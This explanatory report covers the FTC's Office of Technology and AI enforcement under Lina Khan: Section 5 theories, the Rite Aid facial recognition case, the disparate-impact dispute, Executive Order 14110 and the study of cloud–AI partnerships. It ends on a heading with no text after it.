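# The FTC Office of Technology and federal AI enforcement under Lina Khan

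## What was the Office of Technology, and what could it do in an AI case?

The Office of Technology is a team of engineers, data scientists and other technical specialists inside the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces federal consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice. The FTC set it up in February 2023. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency from June 2021 to January 2025, was arguing at the time that existing laws apply to artificial intelligence as they do to any other product or practice. She and officials of three other agencies took this position in a joint statement in April 2023. On this view, the government can bring AI cases without waiting for Congress, but it still has to find out what a particular system does and whether the seller described it truthfully. That work requires technical expertise, and most of the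 FTC's professional staff are lawyers.

### The FTC and Section 5

The FTC Act of 1914 created the agency to stop unfair methods of competition. In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Both prohibitions are in Section 5 of the act. The FTC now has duties under more than 80 laws, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Section 5 is the broadest and the usual basis for an AI case.

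The Commission itself has five seats. The president nominates commissioners, the Senate confirms them, and the president picks one as chair. No more than three may belong to the same party. Congress meant this design to shield commissioners from direct presidential control, which is why lawyers call the FTC an independent agency. The chair runs the staff and chooses its senior managers, but has only one vote, like the other commissioners. Khan could therefore speak only for herself in a speech, and she needed a majority of the commissioners to bring a lawsuit.

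Under Section 5, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found it 53 percent accurate, little better than a coin toss.

An act is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It need not involve a false statement. In December 2023 the FTC applied this test to the drugstore chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition software had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. Store employees followed some of these shoppers around or accused them in front of others. Shoppers could hardly avoid the risk, since Rite Aid had not told them about the software.

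Most such cases end in a consent order, a binding settlement that usually contains no admission of liability. Workado's order bars the company from making misleading claims about how well its products work and requires it to notify eligible customers of the settlement. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can also compel companies to provide information for research, without accusing them of anything. It used these "6(b) studies" to examine partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies and, in 2025, AI companion chatbots.

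### The launch

The commissioners approved the office 4-0 on February 16, 2023, and the FTC announced it the next day, according to Nextgov's *FTC Launches New Office of Technology for 'In-House Skills'*. One of the four, Christine Wilson, was the last Republican on the Commission. Two days earlier, she had announced in the *Wall Street Journal* that she would soon resign over what she called Khan's "abuses of government power". Her vote suggests that hiring technologists was not controversial in itself, even to a commissioner who thought Khan was breaking the rules.

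Stephanie Nguyen became the office's head. She had been the agency's acting chief technology officer for a year before Khan formally appointed her in October 2022, and had earlier worked at the U.S. Digital Service, a federal technology unit, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The agency planned to double its number of technologists, according to FedScoop's *Federal Trade Commission launches an Office of Technology*.

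The FTC announced that the office would support investigations and enforcement actions, advise staff and commissioners on policy and research (6(b) studies, reports, briefings for Congress), and engage with the public and outside experts through workshops and conferences. The FTC's online AI summit in January 2024 and its public challenge to find defenses against voice cloning are examples of this outreach.

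The FTC already had some technologists when the office launched. *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, Nguyen's blog post for the launch, describes how a special board in the 1930s read through masses of radio transcripts looking for false advertising, and staff sent for samples of the products. By 2023, technical experts worked in separate units of the consumer protection and competition bureaus. The new office gave the agency a central team it could assign to any case, including cases outside the technology industry. Nguyen told PopSci for *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy* that the agency needed "to staff up" because the pace of change had made finding experts one case at a time unworkable.

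### From a suspicious claim to an order

The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2024 Congressional Budget Justification* (2023), which Khan sent to Congress less than a month after the office launched, gives the fullest official account of the office's role in investigations. Read alongside the FTC's ordinary procedure, it shows fairly clearly when technologists take part in an investigation. A company might, for example, advertise a hiring tool as 95 percent accurate and free of bias.

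The FTC can learn of a claim about an AI product through complaints from consumers and rivals, or through technologists who follow the market. Nguyen's first example of the office's work was dissecting claims about AI products to see whether the offering was "oozing with snake oil". The lawyers and managers of a bureau decide whether to open an investigation.

The lawyers then need evidence that only the company has. Their main tool is the civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Technologists' help in drafting it matters because a company can answer a vague request for "documents about accuracy" with marketing slides. A better demand covers the test data, the error rates for different groups of applicants, the version of the model on sale when the advertisement ran, and the internal messages about failed tests. The office cannot issue the demand itself. The Commission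 must first authorize compulsory process, as it did for AI products and services generally in November 2023, and a commissioner must sign the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC's General Counsel goes to court.

Once the material arrives, technologists help review and analyze it. For an AI product, that can mean reading code and working out how the company computed its advertised figure. They can check whether the test set was drawn from the same data as the training set, and whether "accuracy" meant agreement with past hiring managers or success in the job. If the company has kept the data, they can rerun the test. They also help develop the theory of the case. Whether a gap between 95 percent and the measured figure is likely to mislead reasonable consumers remains a legal judgment. In an unfairness case, the agency's economists help weigh injury against benefits.

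If the lawyers think the company broke the law, they recommend a complaint, and the commissioners vote on whether they have reason to believe that a violation has occurred. Technologists can brief the commissioners but have no vote, and good technical evidence does not settle a legal dispute. For example, two of the five commissioners dissented in the 2024 case against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool.

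A contested case goes to a federal judge or one of the FTC's own administrative law judges, where technologists may testify as expert witnesses or help find outside ones. More often the company settles, and technologists help design the remedies, which lawyers negotiate and the commissioners approve. An order that forbids a company to use certain data, for example, does little unless its drafters know where the data has been copied and which models were built with it. Monetary relief is harder to get, because a first violation of Section 5 generally carries no fine, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way to get refunds for consumers. A company that breaches an existing order can face civil penalties, so it matters that the order is drafted precisely.

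The office does not act on its own authority at any step in this sequence. It cannot sue, make rules or issue orders, and its influence depends on whether lawyers bring it in and commissioners accept the result.

### The missing record of its casework

The public record gives little indication of how often that happened, because FTC complaints and orders go out in the name of the Commission, whoever did the analysis. In *Tech-Related Programmatic Advances at the FTC*, a summary from the last days of Khan's term, the FTC (2025) wrote that its in-house experts "work directly with attorneys" in the two enforcement bureaus. According to the summary in MLex's *US FTC technology office highlights key enforcement actions, remedies* (2025), Nguyen issued a statement at the same time that listed product bans and limits on data collection as advances across the whole agency, which had benefited from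 the office "and other investments". This is a general claim about the office's usefulness, made by its own head.

In her launch post, Nguyen wrote that her team was helping the agency, and gave as examples requirements that companies use phishing-resistant logins and publish a schedule for deleting data. Her notes cite the orders against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, and Chegg, an education company. Both are data security cases, and both orders date from January 2023, a month before the office formally existed. They show what FTC technologists could add to a remedy. The office's role in the AI cases of the following two years is mostly undocumented, and its job description is not enough evidence to credit it with a particular result.

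The office's size is nearly as unclear. FedScoop reported the plan to double the number of technologists but didn't give the starting number. The FTC's budget documents include the office in support functions without listing it separately. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* put support at 294 full-time posts and $178.4 million across both of the agency's missions for fiscal year 2025. That total also has to cover lawyers in the General Counsel's office, computer systems, personnel and other functions, so the office can have been only a small part of it.

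The FTC's figures for the agency as a whole show how little room there was to grow:

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Full-time equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $430.0 million | 1,217 |
| 2024 | $425.7 million | 1,292 |
| 2025 | $425.7 million | 1,225 |
| 2026 | $383.6 million | not yet reported |

Khan had asked for $590 million and 1,690 posts for 2024. Her request listed new posts by office, down to two for congressional relations, but had no entry for the Office of Technology. She did justify some of the new posts in the enforcement bureaus by citing the need to understand fast-changing technology. Congress gave the FTC less money than it had the year before.

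### After January 2025

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, became chairman on January 20, 2025. Three weeks later Jake Denton replaced Nguyen as chief technology officer. Denton had graduated from college in 2021 and worked as a technology policy researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025). On March 18 President Trump removed the two Democratic commissioners. In April representatives of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, moved into the FTC's building. Axios (2025) reported in May that the agency had lost staff, though far fewer than many other agencies. Ferguson's first budget request proposed 1,100 positions, 15 percent below the agency's headcount on the day he took over.

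The office survived all this. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025), dated December 5, lists Ian Mason as the office's acting head and shows only two of the five Commission seats filled. The office's web page under Mason lists the same three functions as in 2023, and the FTC still counted it among its support offices in April 2026. Its current size and most of its work are unknown, but the FTC has kept bringing AI cases. The Workado order became final under Ferguson, and the agency settled with Ascend Ecom, which allegedly promised easy income from AI-powered online stores. Both are deception cases, consistent with the forecast in *The FTC's Privacy Program* (Freeman and Bowling, 2025) that deception claims would continue and that Republicans would use unfairness claims more sparingly.

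There are signs that the office has lost standing. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FTC (2026) named four components that carry out its work, and the Office of Technology was not one of them. This proves little, because the General Counsel's office was also missing. The office had an acting head for months, which is perhaps better evidence that the post was not a priority. The FTC has also changed how it describes itself. In her budget request for fiscal year 2024, Khan opened the case for funds by calling the FTC "an independent agency". Ferguson dropped that phrase from the matching passage in his first request, sent in May 2025 for fiscal year 2026, and began the passage with "The Trump-Vance FTC" in his request for fiscal year 2027, sent in April 2026.

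The FTC has also taken down some of what its technologists wrote. In August and September 2025, it removed three AI posts from Khan's tenure, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*, which relied on reporting by *Wired*. One of them, "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI", carried the byline of FTC technologists. Another made the case for AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, even though the administration's own AI Action Plan encourages such models. In March the agency had deleted more than 300 posts, most of them from Khan's tenure, and *Wired* reported that doing so without preserving them might violate federal records law. Nguyen's launch post was still online in 2026, and a list of AI-related statements on the FTC's site still included Khan's formal statements in individual cases. The removals did not change the reach of Section 5, because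 blog posts never bound companies or courts, but companies lost some guidance on how FTC staff had read it.

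## What did the April 2023 joint statement claim, and did existing law bear it out?

On April 25, 2023, two months after the FTC set up the Office of Technology, Chopra, Clarke and two other federal officials wrote in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* that existing law already covers AI. They said their legal authorities apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". Most of their claims about the FTC's authority rested on familiar law, but the claim about discrimination did not, and the FTC has since abandoned it.

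### Four agencies and their laws

The signers of the joint statement were Rohit Chopra, director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB); Kristen Clarke, head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division; Charlotte Burrows, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC); and Khan, chair of the FTC. No other FTC commissioner signed, so the statement records Khan's position, not a Commission decision.

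The officials defined "automated systems" broadly, as software and algorithmic processes, including AI, that automate workflows and help people complete tasks or make decisions. This definition covers a simple program for ranking job applicants as well as a chatbot, so the agencies don't have to argue over whether a product is really AI.

Each agency relied on its own statutes, and each had already applied them to software. The CFPB had told lenders in a 2022 circular that they must explain why they turn down an applicant, however complex their algorithm is. The Civil Rights Division had told a federal court that the Fair Housing Act covers tenant-screening algorithms. The EEOC had explained how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software. The FTC had Section 5, which covers most of the economy but does not mention discrimination, unlike the other agencies' civil rights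 laws.

According to Chopra and colleagues, discrimination can enter an automated system in three ways. First, the data may be unrepresentative or reflect past bias, or the system may pick up patterns that stand in for race or sex. Second, the model may be a "black box" whose workings even its developer does not understand. Third, developers may misjudge who will use the system or for what purpose.

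Opacity is a good reason for an enforcement agency to hire engineers. If a company can't explain how its system reaches a result, its managers' testimony will not settle whether the system treats people fairly. Someone has to test it, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The law firm McDermott (2023) wrote that the FTC's Office of Technology was "expected to take the lead in this area", but the four officials did not name the office in their statement, and the FTC did not mention it in that day's press release.

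Khan put the argument bluntly in the FTC's press release: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." At the press event, she extended it beyond discrimination, warning that a handful of firms controlled the data, cloud services and computing power that AI startups need, and that incumbents might be tempted to crush or absorb new rivals (O'Brien, 2023, *FTC Chair Lina Khan says she will ‘not hesitate to crack down’*). A year later, she made the same point about collusion and price fixing (PYMNTS, *Regulators Not ‘Dazzled’ by AI Companies’ Attempts to Avoid Scrutiny*).

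A note at the end of the joint statement describes it as informational and unenforceable, with no new rights or obligations. This is consistent with the agencies' argument that existing law already applies, which would make new duties unnecessary. A company that ignored the statement would break no rule, but would risk a lawsuit under one of the older statutes. The statement's force therefore depended on whether the agencies had read those statutes correctly.

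### What the FTC could already enforce

The officials warned that a company may violate the FTC Act if it makes unsubstantiated claims about AI, deploys AI before taking steps to assess and mitigate its risks, or uses automated tools that have discriminatory impacts. They added that the FTC had made firms destroy algorithms trained on data that the firms should not have collected.

The warning about unsubstantiated claims rested on settled law. Advertising software's accuracy rate without evidence is deceptive, just as advertising a painkiller's effectiveness without evidence is. Decades earlier, courts had upheld the FTC's demand for evidence behind advertising claims, as in *Thompson Medical v. FTC* (1986), which concerned a pain-relief cream.

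Careless deployment falls under the unfairness test, where the officials were extending an established theory. The FTC had long treated poor data security as unfair when it exposed consumers to harm, and a federal appeals court upheld its authority to do so in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015). Even Phillips (2022), a critic of the agency's broader ambitions, listed data security among the harms that unfairness had properly reached in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*. A company that installs an untested AI system and ignores its errors looks much like one that leaves customer records unprotected. But no court had yet ruled on applying the theory to AI when the officials published their warning.

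Destroying an algorithm is a remedy, so the FTC must first establish a violation. The reason for the remedy is that a model keeps what it has learned from its training data, so a company that deletes only the data can still profit from having collected it. The officials linked to two examples, a 2021 settlement with the developer of a photo app and a 2022 case against the company formerly known as Weight Watchers over children's data. Both companies settled, so neither case showed whether a judge would order an algorithm destroyed over a company's objection.

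### Rite Aid

The December 2023 case against Rite Aid was the first big test of the warning about careless deployment. The company used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. According to the FTC's account of its complaint, employees uploaded photos of people the company suspected of crimes, and Rite Aid told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The resulting watchlist included tens of thousands of people. Many of the photos were low-quality images from security cameras or employees' phones.

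When the system matched a shopper to a photo, employees received an alert on a company phone. In most cases, the instruction attached to the photo was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

The matches were often implausible. In one five-day period, the system generated more than 900 alerts for a single photo, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another photo, which staff in the Bronx had uploaded, produced more than 1,000 alerts over several months, 99 percent of them from around Los Angeles. Rite Aid had reason to expect errors, because its first vendor had disclaimed in writing any promise of accuracy. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never asked either of its two vendors for test results. Rite Aid also did not track false matches, and its training materials barely covered them.

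Employees ordered some people out before they could buy their medicine and accused others of theft in front of their children. CBS News reported from the complaint that one employee searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and that her mother said she had to miss work because the girl was so distraught. The FTC also said false matches were more likely in stores in neighborhoods where Black or Asian people were the largest group.

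Lawyers took particular notice of this last allegation. The FTC described the settlement as its first enforcement action over alleged discrimination by automated decision-making, according to *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Dori, 2024). The legal theory was more conventional than that description suggests. The FTC alleged that the facial recognition practice was unfair and that Rite Aid had failed to run the security program required by a 2010 order, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023). It brought no separate count for discrimination. The racial pattern showed that Rite Aid had ignored a foreseeable risk, but the case did not depend on the FTC's most disputed claim, because a falsely accused white shopper would have suffered the same kind of injury.

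All three sitting commissioners, who were Democrats, approved the complaint and proposed order. The order bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. Rite Aid must delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and tell outside companies to do the same. If the company later uses another automated biometric system, it must test the system, notify people it adds to the database or acts against, answer their complaints, and shut the system down if it cannot control the risks.

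One of the three, Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, wanted other companies to treat the order as a model. Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus* quotes him calling it "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like". But a consent order binds only the company that signs it.

Rite Aid is good evidence for the existing-law view because the FTC used a general ban from 1938 against a harmful AI practice and did not need a statute on facial recognition. The case is weaker evidence that the theory would survive in court, because Rite Aid was bankrupt and settled. The FTC also sued three years after the alleged conduct ended, and the terms it announced included no payment to the shoppers.

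### The April 2024 version

The agencies issued an expanded statement on April 4, 2024. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) added the Departments of Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Labor. The Justice Department's Civil Division also joined the statement, alongside its Civil Rights Division. The definition of automated systems, the three sources of discrimination and the note that the statement has no legal effect stayed the same.

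The passage on the FTC changed more. The facial recognition ban replaced the three warnings of 2023 and was followed by the line about destroying algorithms. This improved the argument about existing law, since a completed case is better evidence than a warning. The new departments added further statutes and policies. Labor, for instance, explained that it would examine federal contractors' AI hiring tools for adverse impact as it would any other selection method.

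The EEOC's entry now cited a document on how hiring algorithms can lead to disparate impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. A model can learn to use postal codes as a stand-in for race without anyone intending to discriminate, so a law that requires proof of intent will often not apply.

### Discrimination as an unfair practice

Some statutes clearly allow disparate-impact claims, including the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court has held. Using Section 5 for such claims was much bolder. Chopra had argued for it in 2020, when he was an FTC commissioner and wanted the agency to use its unfairness authority against "discriminatory algorithms and practices in the economy".

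The theory first won a majority in October 2022, in a case against the car dealer Passport Automotive that did not involve AI. The joint statement's paragraph on the FTC links to the majority's explanation of that case. The FTC alleged that Passport charged Black and Latino customers more for financing and fees. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already bans discrimination in lending, but the majority added a discrimination count under Section 5 for the same conduct. The overall vote was 4-1, according to the FTC, but the split on the Section 5 count was 3-2 because Christine Wilson, who voted for the case, joined Phillips in rejecting that count.

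Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, a Republican, made the fullest case against it in August 2024, when the FTC settled with another car dealer, Coulter Motor Company. The FTC alleged that Latino customers paid nearly $1,200 more in interest and add-on charges than similar white customers. Holyoak supported the count under the credit law. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting and Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected to the Section 5 count on several grounds:

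- Civil rights laws ban discrimination in so many words, list the groups they protect and name a setting such as housing or employment. Section 5 does none of this.
- A federal judge in Texas had rejected the same idea in *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB* (2023), where the CFPB relied on an unfairness provision with nearly identical wording.
- Section 5 requires an unfair act or practice. In a disparate-impact case the practice is often a neutral policy, and she thought the majority had skipped over the question of what was unfair about it.
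- Businesses afraid of liability for statistical gaps might start to take race into account in everyday decisions.
- The count covered the same conduct as the credit claim and won customers nothing extra. To Holyoak, its only purpose was to widen the agency's power.

Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya (2024), in *Joint Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan, Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, replied by asking which part of the unfairness test Holyoak thought was missing. They asked whether Latino customers had paid more, whether they could reasonably have avoided it, and whether charging them more benefited consumers or competition. They added that breaking a civil rights law should not give a company immunity under Section 5.

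The reply is stronger than it may look, because Congress defined unfairness by its effects on consumers and did not exclude injuries that fall mainly on one group. But it doesn't answer Holyoak's main objection, that Congress never gave the FTC this authority. She pointed out that calling conduct immune from the law assumes the law covers it.

The majority's tactics also suggest that it doubted the theory. One day after the Coulter settlement, the FTC brought a very similar case against Asbury Automotive, a dealer that intended to fight, and left out the Section 5 discrimination count. Ferguson (2024) noted that Coulter's settlement kept judges from reviewing the theory, while the Asbury case could have reached a federal appeals court. The majority may have had other reasons, but his inference that it wanted to avoid a ruling is persuasive. In April 2023, then, the officials had presented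 as existing law a theory that no court had accepted for Section 5, and a court rejected the most similar theory later that year.

### What happened from 2025

Neither version of the joint statement had legal force, so a new administration could change course without repealing anything. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent they include disparate-impact liability. In July the FTC dropped the credit discrimination count from the Asbury case because it had no evidence of intent to discriminate.

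Other agencies went further in 2026. In April the CFPB issued a rule that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination, and in June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reached the same conclusion. In a separate opinion that month, the office concluded that disparate-impact liability in employment, as certain EEOC guidelines had framed it, was unconstitutional. By then, three of the four agencies behind the 2023 statement had either narrowed the law that lets the government act against biased systems without proving intent or seen the Justice Department challenge it.

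The FTC followed on August 7, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* rules out disparate-impact claims under any law and all discrimination claims under Section 5, including claims of intentional discrimination. The agency will still pursue intentional discrimination under the credit law. The vote on the statement was 2-0.

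Much of the FTC's reasoning came from the earlier dissents by Phillips, Holyoak and Ferguson. It is fairly persuasive on Section 5, but the FTC had more contrary case law to answer on the credit law. Khan and colleagues had written in 2024 that every court to consider the question had accepted disparate-impact claims under that law. The FTC answered that those courts had not applied the test the Supreme Court set out in a 2015 housing case, and that no appeals court had decided the question.

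The Commission also reopened old settlements with car dealers. Napleton had agreed to pay $10 million, Passport more than $3.3 million and Coulter $2.6 million, according to Auto Remarketing's *FTC reviews 3 dealer group settlements after abandoning disparate impact*. The FTC announced agreements to change "certain compliance-related obligations" for Napleton, Passport and an individual formerly associated with Coulter. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reported a broader change, saying the FTC would no longer monitor or enforce the settlements.

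The August policy is not binding, and a later Commission could reverse it. The policy does not cover deception or stop the FTC from suing a company that carelessly deploys a dangerous system. The facial recognition count against Rite Aid could probably go ahead today if the FTC left out the allegations about race. Disparate-impact liability also still exists under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) warned lenders.

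### The argument that existing law leaves gaps

Some people who wanted the FTC to act, including Chopra, thought existing laws were not enough. In the 2020 speech that Holyoak quoted against him, Chopra explained that civil rights statutes cover particular sectors, that "many areas of the economy are not covered", and that the FTC Act could serve as a "gap-filler". *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, makes a related argument about AI, proposing that the FTC use its unfairness authority against practices that discrimination law is unlikely to reach.

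The Consumer Federation of America (2024), an advocacy group, stressed that customers can rarely see what others paid. It argued that thousands of car buyers would never have learned they were overcharged without the FTC's cases. When an algorithm quotes someone a higher price, that person can rarely see what others paid either.

Khan also saw a different gap. At a Stanford event, she worried about AI-enabled scams in the absence of a clear "liability regime", according to SIEPR's *FTC's Lina Khan warns Big Tech over AI*. This is consistent with her statement that there is no AI exemption, because a law can apply to AI and still leave it unclear who is liable for the harm.

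Holyoak and the present Commission do not deny that the civil rights statutes cover only certain sectors. They argue that Congress chose those limits and only Congress can change them. They are probably right about the law, but their position leaves a gap in coverage. Suppose a furniture store's pricing software charges Latino customers more, without anyone intending it. The Fair Housing Act does not apply to furniture, the credit law does not apply to cash sales, and since August 2026 the FTC will not treat the disparity as unfair. Unless the store also lied about its prices or broke a state law, the customers would probably have no legal remedy until Congress changed the law.

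## What did Executive Order 14110 ask of the FTC, and what followed?

Congress passed no general AI law in 2023, so President Biden worked through existing agencies. On October 30, six months after the joint statement, he signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal departments dozens of AI assignments, many with deadlines. He gave the FTC no assignments in the order but encouraged it to consider using its existing powers. Most of the FTC's AI work over the next 15 months grew out of work it had started before the order.

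### The wording of the order

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, names the FTC only once, in section 5.3 on competition. There, the head of each agency developing AI policy "shall" use its authorities to promote competition, including by addressing concentrated control of key inputs, but the FTC "is encouraged to consider, as it deems appropriate," whether to use its existing authorities. The stated aims were to ensure fair competition in AI and to protect consumers and workers, and Biden singled out only the FTC's rulemaking power.

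Several other passages apply to the FTC as one of the "independent regulatory agencies", a group that federal law lists by name.

| Section | Subject | Request to independent regulatory agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3(a) | Critical infrastructure | "Encouraged" to contribute to risk assessments and to consider making security guidance mandatory |
| 5.2(a) | Research computing | "Encouraged" to report data and computing resources they could share with a national pilot program |
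| 7.1(a) | Civil rights | Heads of their civil rights offices "encouraged to join" a meeting on algorithmic discrimination |
| 8(a) | Consumer protection | "Encouraged" to consider using all their powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy |
| 12(c) | White House AI Council | The council's chair "may" invite them |

Section 8 is the most relevant of these to the FTC. It also covers clarifying how existing rules apply to AI, including companies' responsibility to check and monitor AI services they buy from others. Rite Aid's alleged failure to ask its vendors for test results is the kind of conduct this provision addresses.

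Biden also backed Khan's view that existing law applies to AI. In the order's statement of principles, he declared that using AI does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations and that the government "will enforce existing consumer protection laws". The statement did not add to the FTC's powers.

Executive Order 14110 does not name the FTC's Office of Technology. It gives many duties to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, a White House office with a similar name.

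### Why Biden "encouraged" the FTC

The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies, so the "shall" in section 5.3, on competition, did not bind the FTC, even though competition is one of its two main responsibilities. The drafters kept this distinction even within single sentences. In one on tenant screening, the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development "shall" issue guidance within 180 days, while the director of the CFPB "is encouraged to" do so.

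The reason was a 1935 Supreme Court decision, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, which upheld a provision of the FTC Act that lets the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A president can fire a cabinet secretary who ignores an instruction, but Biden could not lawfully have fired a commissioner just for disagreeing with him about AI. He had used the same careful wording toward the FTC in his 2021 order on competition.

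It is therefore imprecise to say that Biden "tasked" the FTC with anything. The agency had no deadline to meet or report to file. The encouragement may still have had some influence, since Biden had chosen Khan as chair and she already agreed with him.

### What the FTC did next

The FTC took four notable steps on AI within four months of the order. Its announcements did not present any of them as a response to Biden.

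The voice cloning challenge came first, on November 16, 2023. The FTC offered a top prize of $25,000 for ways to protect people from scammers who imitate a relative's voice. In April 2024 it split $35,000 among three winners. One team's software detects cloned speech, another's adds small distortions to a recording so that cloning software fails, and the third's checks that a recording is of a live human speaker. Staff probably began designing the challenge before the order, which was issued only 17 days earlier, and the FTC had already warned consumers about such scams in March 2023. Office of Technology staff helped write the FTC's public explanation of the challenge.

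Five days later, the commissioners voted 3-0 for a resolution that, for ten years, lets staff seek compulsory demands in AI investigations without getting a new resolution for each one. This saved time but did not open a new field of enforcement. The *Washington Post* had reported in July that the FTC was already investigating OpenAI and had sent it a long demand for records. The order left one faint trace in the FTC's announcement, which described AI and generative AI in terms so close to Biden's definitions that the drafters had probably read them. The announcement named lawyers in a regional office as the lead staff and did not mention the technologists.

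The third step was the partnerships study, in January 2024. The fourth came on February 15, when the FTC finished a rule, begun in 2021, against impersonating businesses and government agencies, and proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals. Khan cited AI tools that let fraudsters imitate people "with eerie precision". The FTC also asked for comment on making companies liable if they supply a product knowing, or having reason to know, that customers will use it for illegal impersonation. Under this theory, known as "means and instrumentalities", a firm breaks Section 5 by supplying others with the tools to deceive. Such a provision could have reached the makers of voice cloning software. The extension to individuals was still only a proposal when Khan left office, and the Office of Technology's contribution to it is unknown.

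The FTC also brought more cases, including five it announced together in September 2024 as Operation AI Comply. It relied on its existing powers for these and never proposed a general rule on AI, although Biden had singled out its rulemaking power.

### The study of AI partnerships

On January 25, 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to answer questions under section 6(b), its power to compel information for research. The agency wanted to understand Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's relationships with Anthropic. In each, a company that rents out computing power had invested in a developer that needs huge amounts of it.

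The companies had 45 days to respond. The FTC asked for the agreements, the strategic reasons behind them, and details of how they worked in practice, including who had a say over product releases and what the partners discussed at regular meetings. It also asked about market shares, competition for the inputs AI needs, and what the companies had told other governments.

Khan announced the study at the Office of Technology's AI summit that day. In her speech she said the FTC would look for bottlenecks in the supply of chips, cloud services, data and models. She wanted liability to fall on the companies with the ability and control to prevent harm, even if they were several steps away from the consumer. She also wanted some sensitive data kept out of model training. These were her own priorities, but the Commission voted 3-0 to issue the 6(b) orders.

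The staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, appeared on January 17, 2025, three days before Khan's chairmanship ended. Staff found that the cloud companies had received financial stakes in the developers and rights to a share of their revenue or profits. The cloud companies also held varying rights to be consulted, to control some decisions and to limit the developers' dealings with rival clouds. In return, the developers got capital and discounted access to scarce computing power.

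Much of the invested money also came back. The developers had committed to spend a large part of it on their investor's cloud services, an arrangement staff called "circular spending". If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's servers, the investor gains a large customer and its rivals lose the chance to compete for most of that business. (The figures are only an illustration.)

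Staff listed three possible harms to competition. The partnerships might leave other startups short of computing power and engineers. They might make it expensive for a developer to switch cloud providers, because of its contract and because engineers have fitted its models to one company's chips. And the cloud companies might learn technical and business secrets that their competitors could not get.

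The report is better evidence of how the deals worked than of their effect on the market. Staff examined only three partnerships, all very large, and had no comparable group of developers without such investors. They did not measure effects on prices or on new companies' chances, and did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Because the FTC must protect confidential business information, staff often described terms without identifying the partnership, so readers cannot always tell who held which right. The terms also changed quickly. Four days after publication, Microsoft announced that OpenAI could buy new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it.

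All five commissioners voted to release the report, though Ferguson and Holyoak objected to part of it. The Office of Technology's role is clearer than usual because the FTC technology blog, which the office runs, published a companion piece explaining the findings.

Of the four steps, the study fits the order best, because the order mentions concentrated control of key inputs, but the FTC would probably have done the study anyway. The Office of Technology and the Bureau of Competition had already raised the same concern in a June 2023 blog post on generative AI, and Khan had raised it at the launch of the joint statement.

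### What the revocation undid

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order. The revocation withdrew instructions to departments, such as the one telling the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests.

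The revocation withdrew the order's encouragement to the FTC but changed nothing else for the agency. Section 5 stayed the same, the resolution on compulsory demands still had almost nine years to run, the rule on impersonating businesses and government agencies remained in force, and companies were still bound by their consent orders.

Trump's changes to the Commission's membership did more to alter the FTC's course. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for a review of the FTC's earlier investigations and orders to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December, the Commission set aside its order against Rytr.

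### From "encouraged" to "shall"

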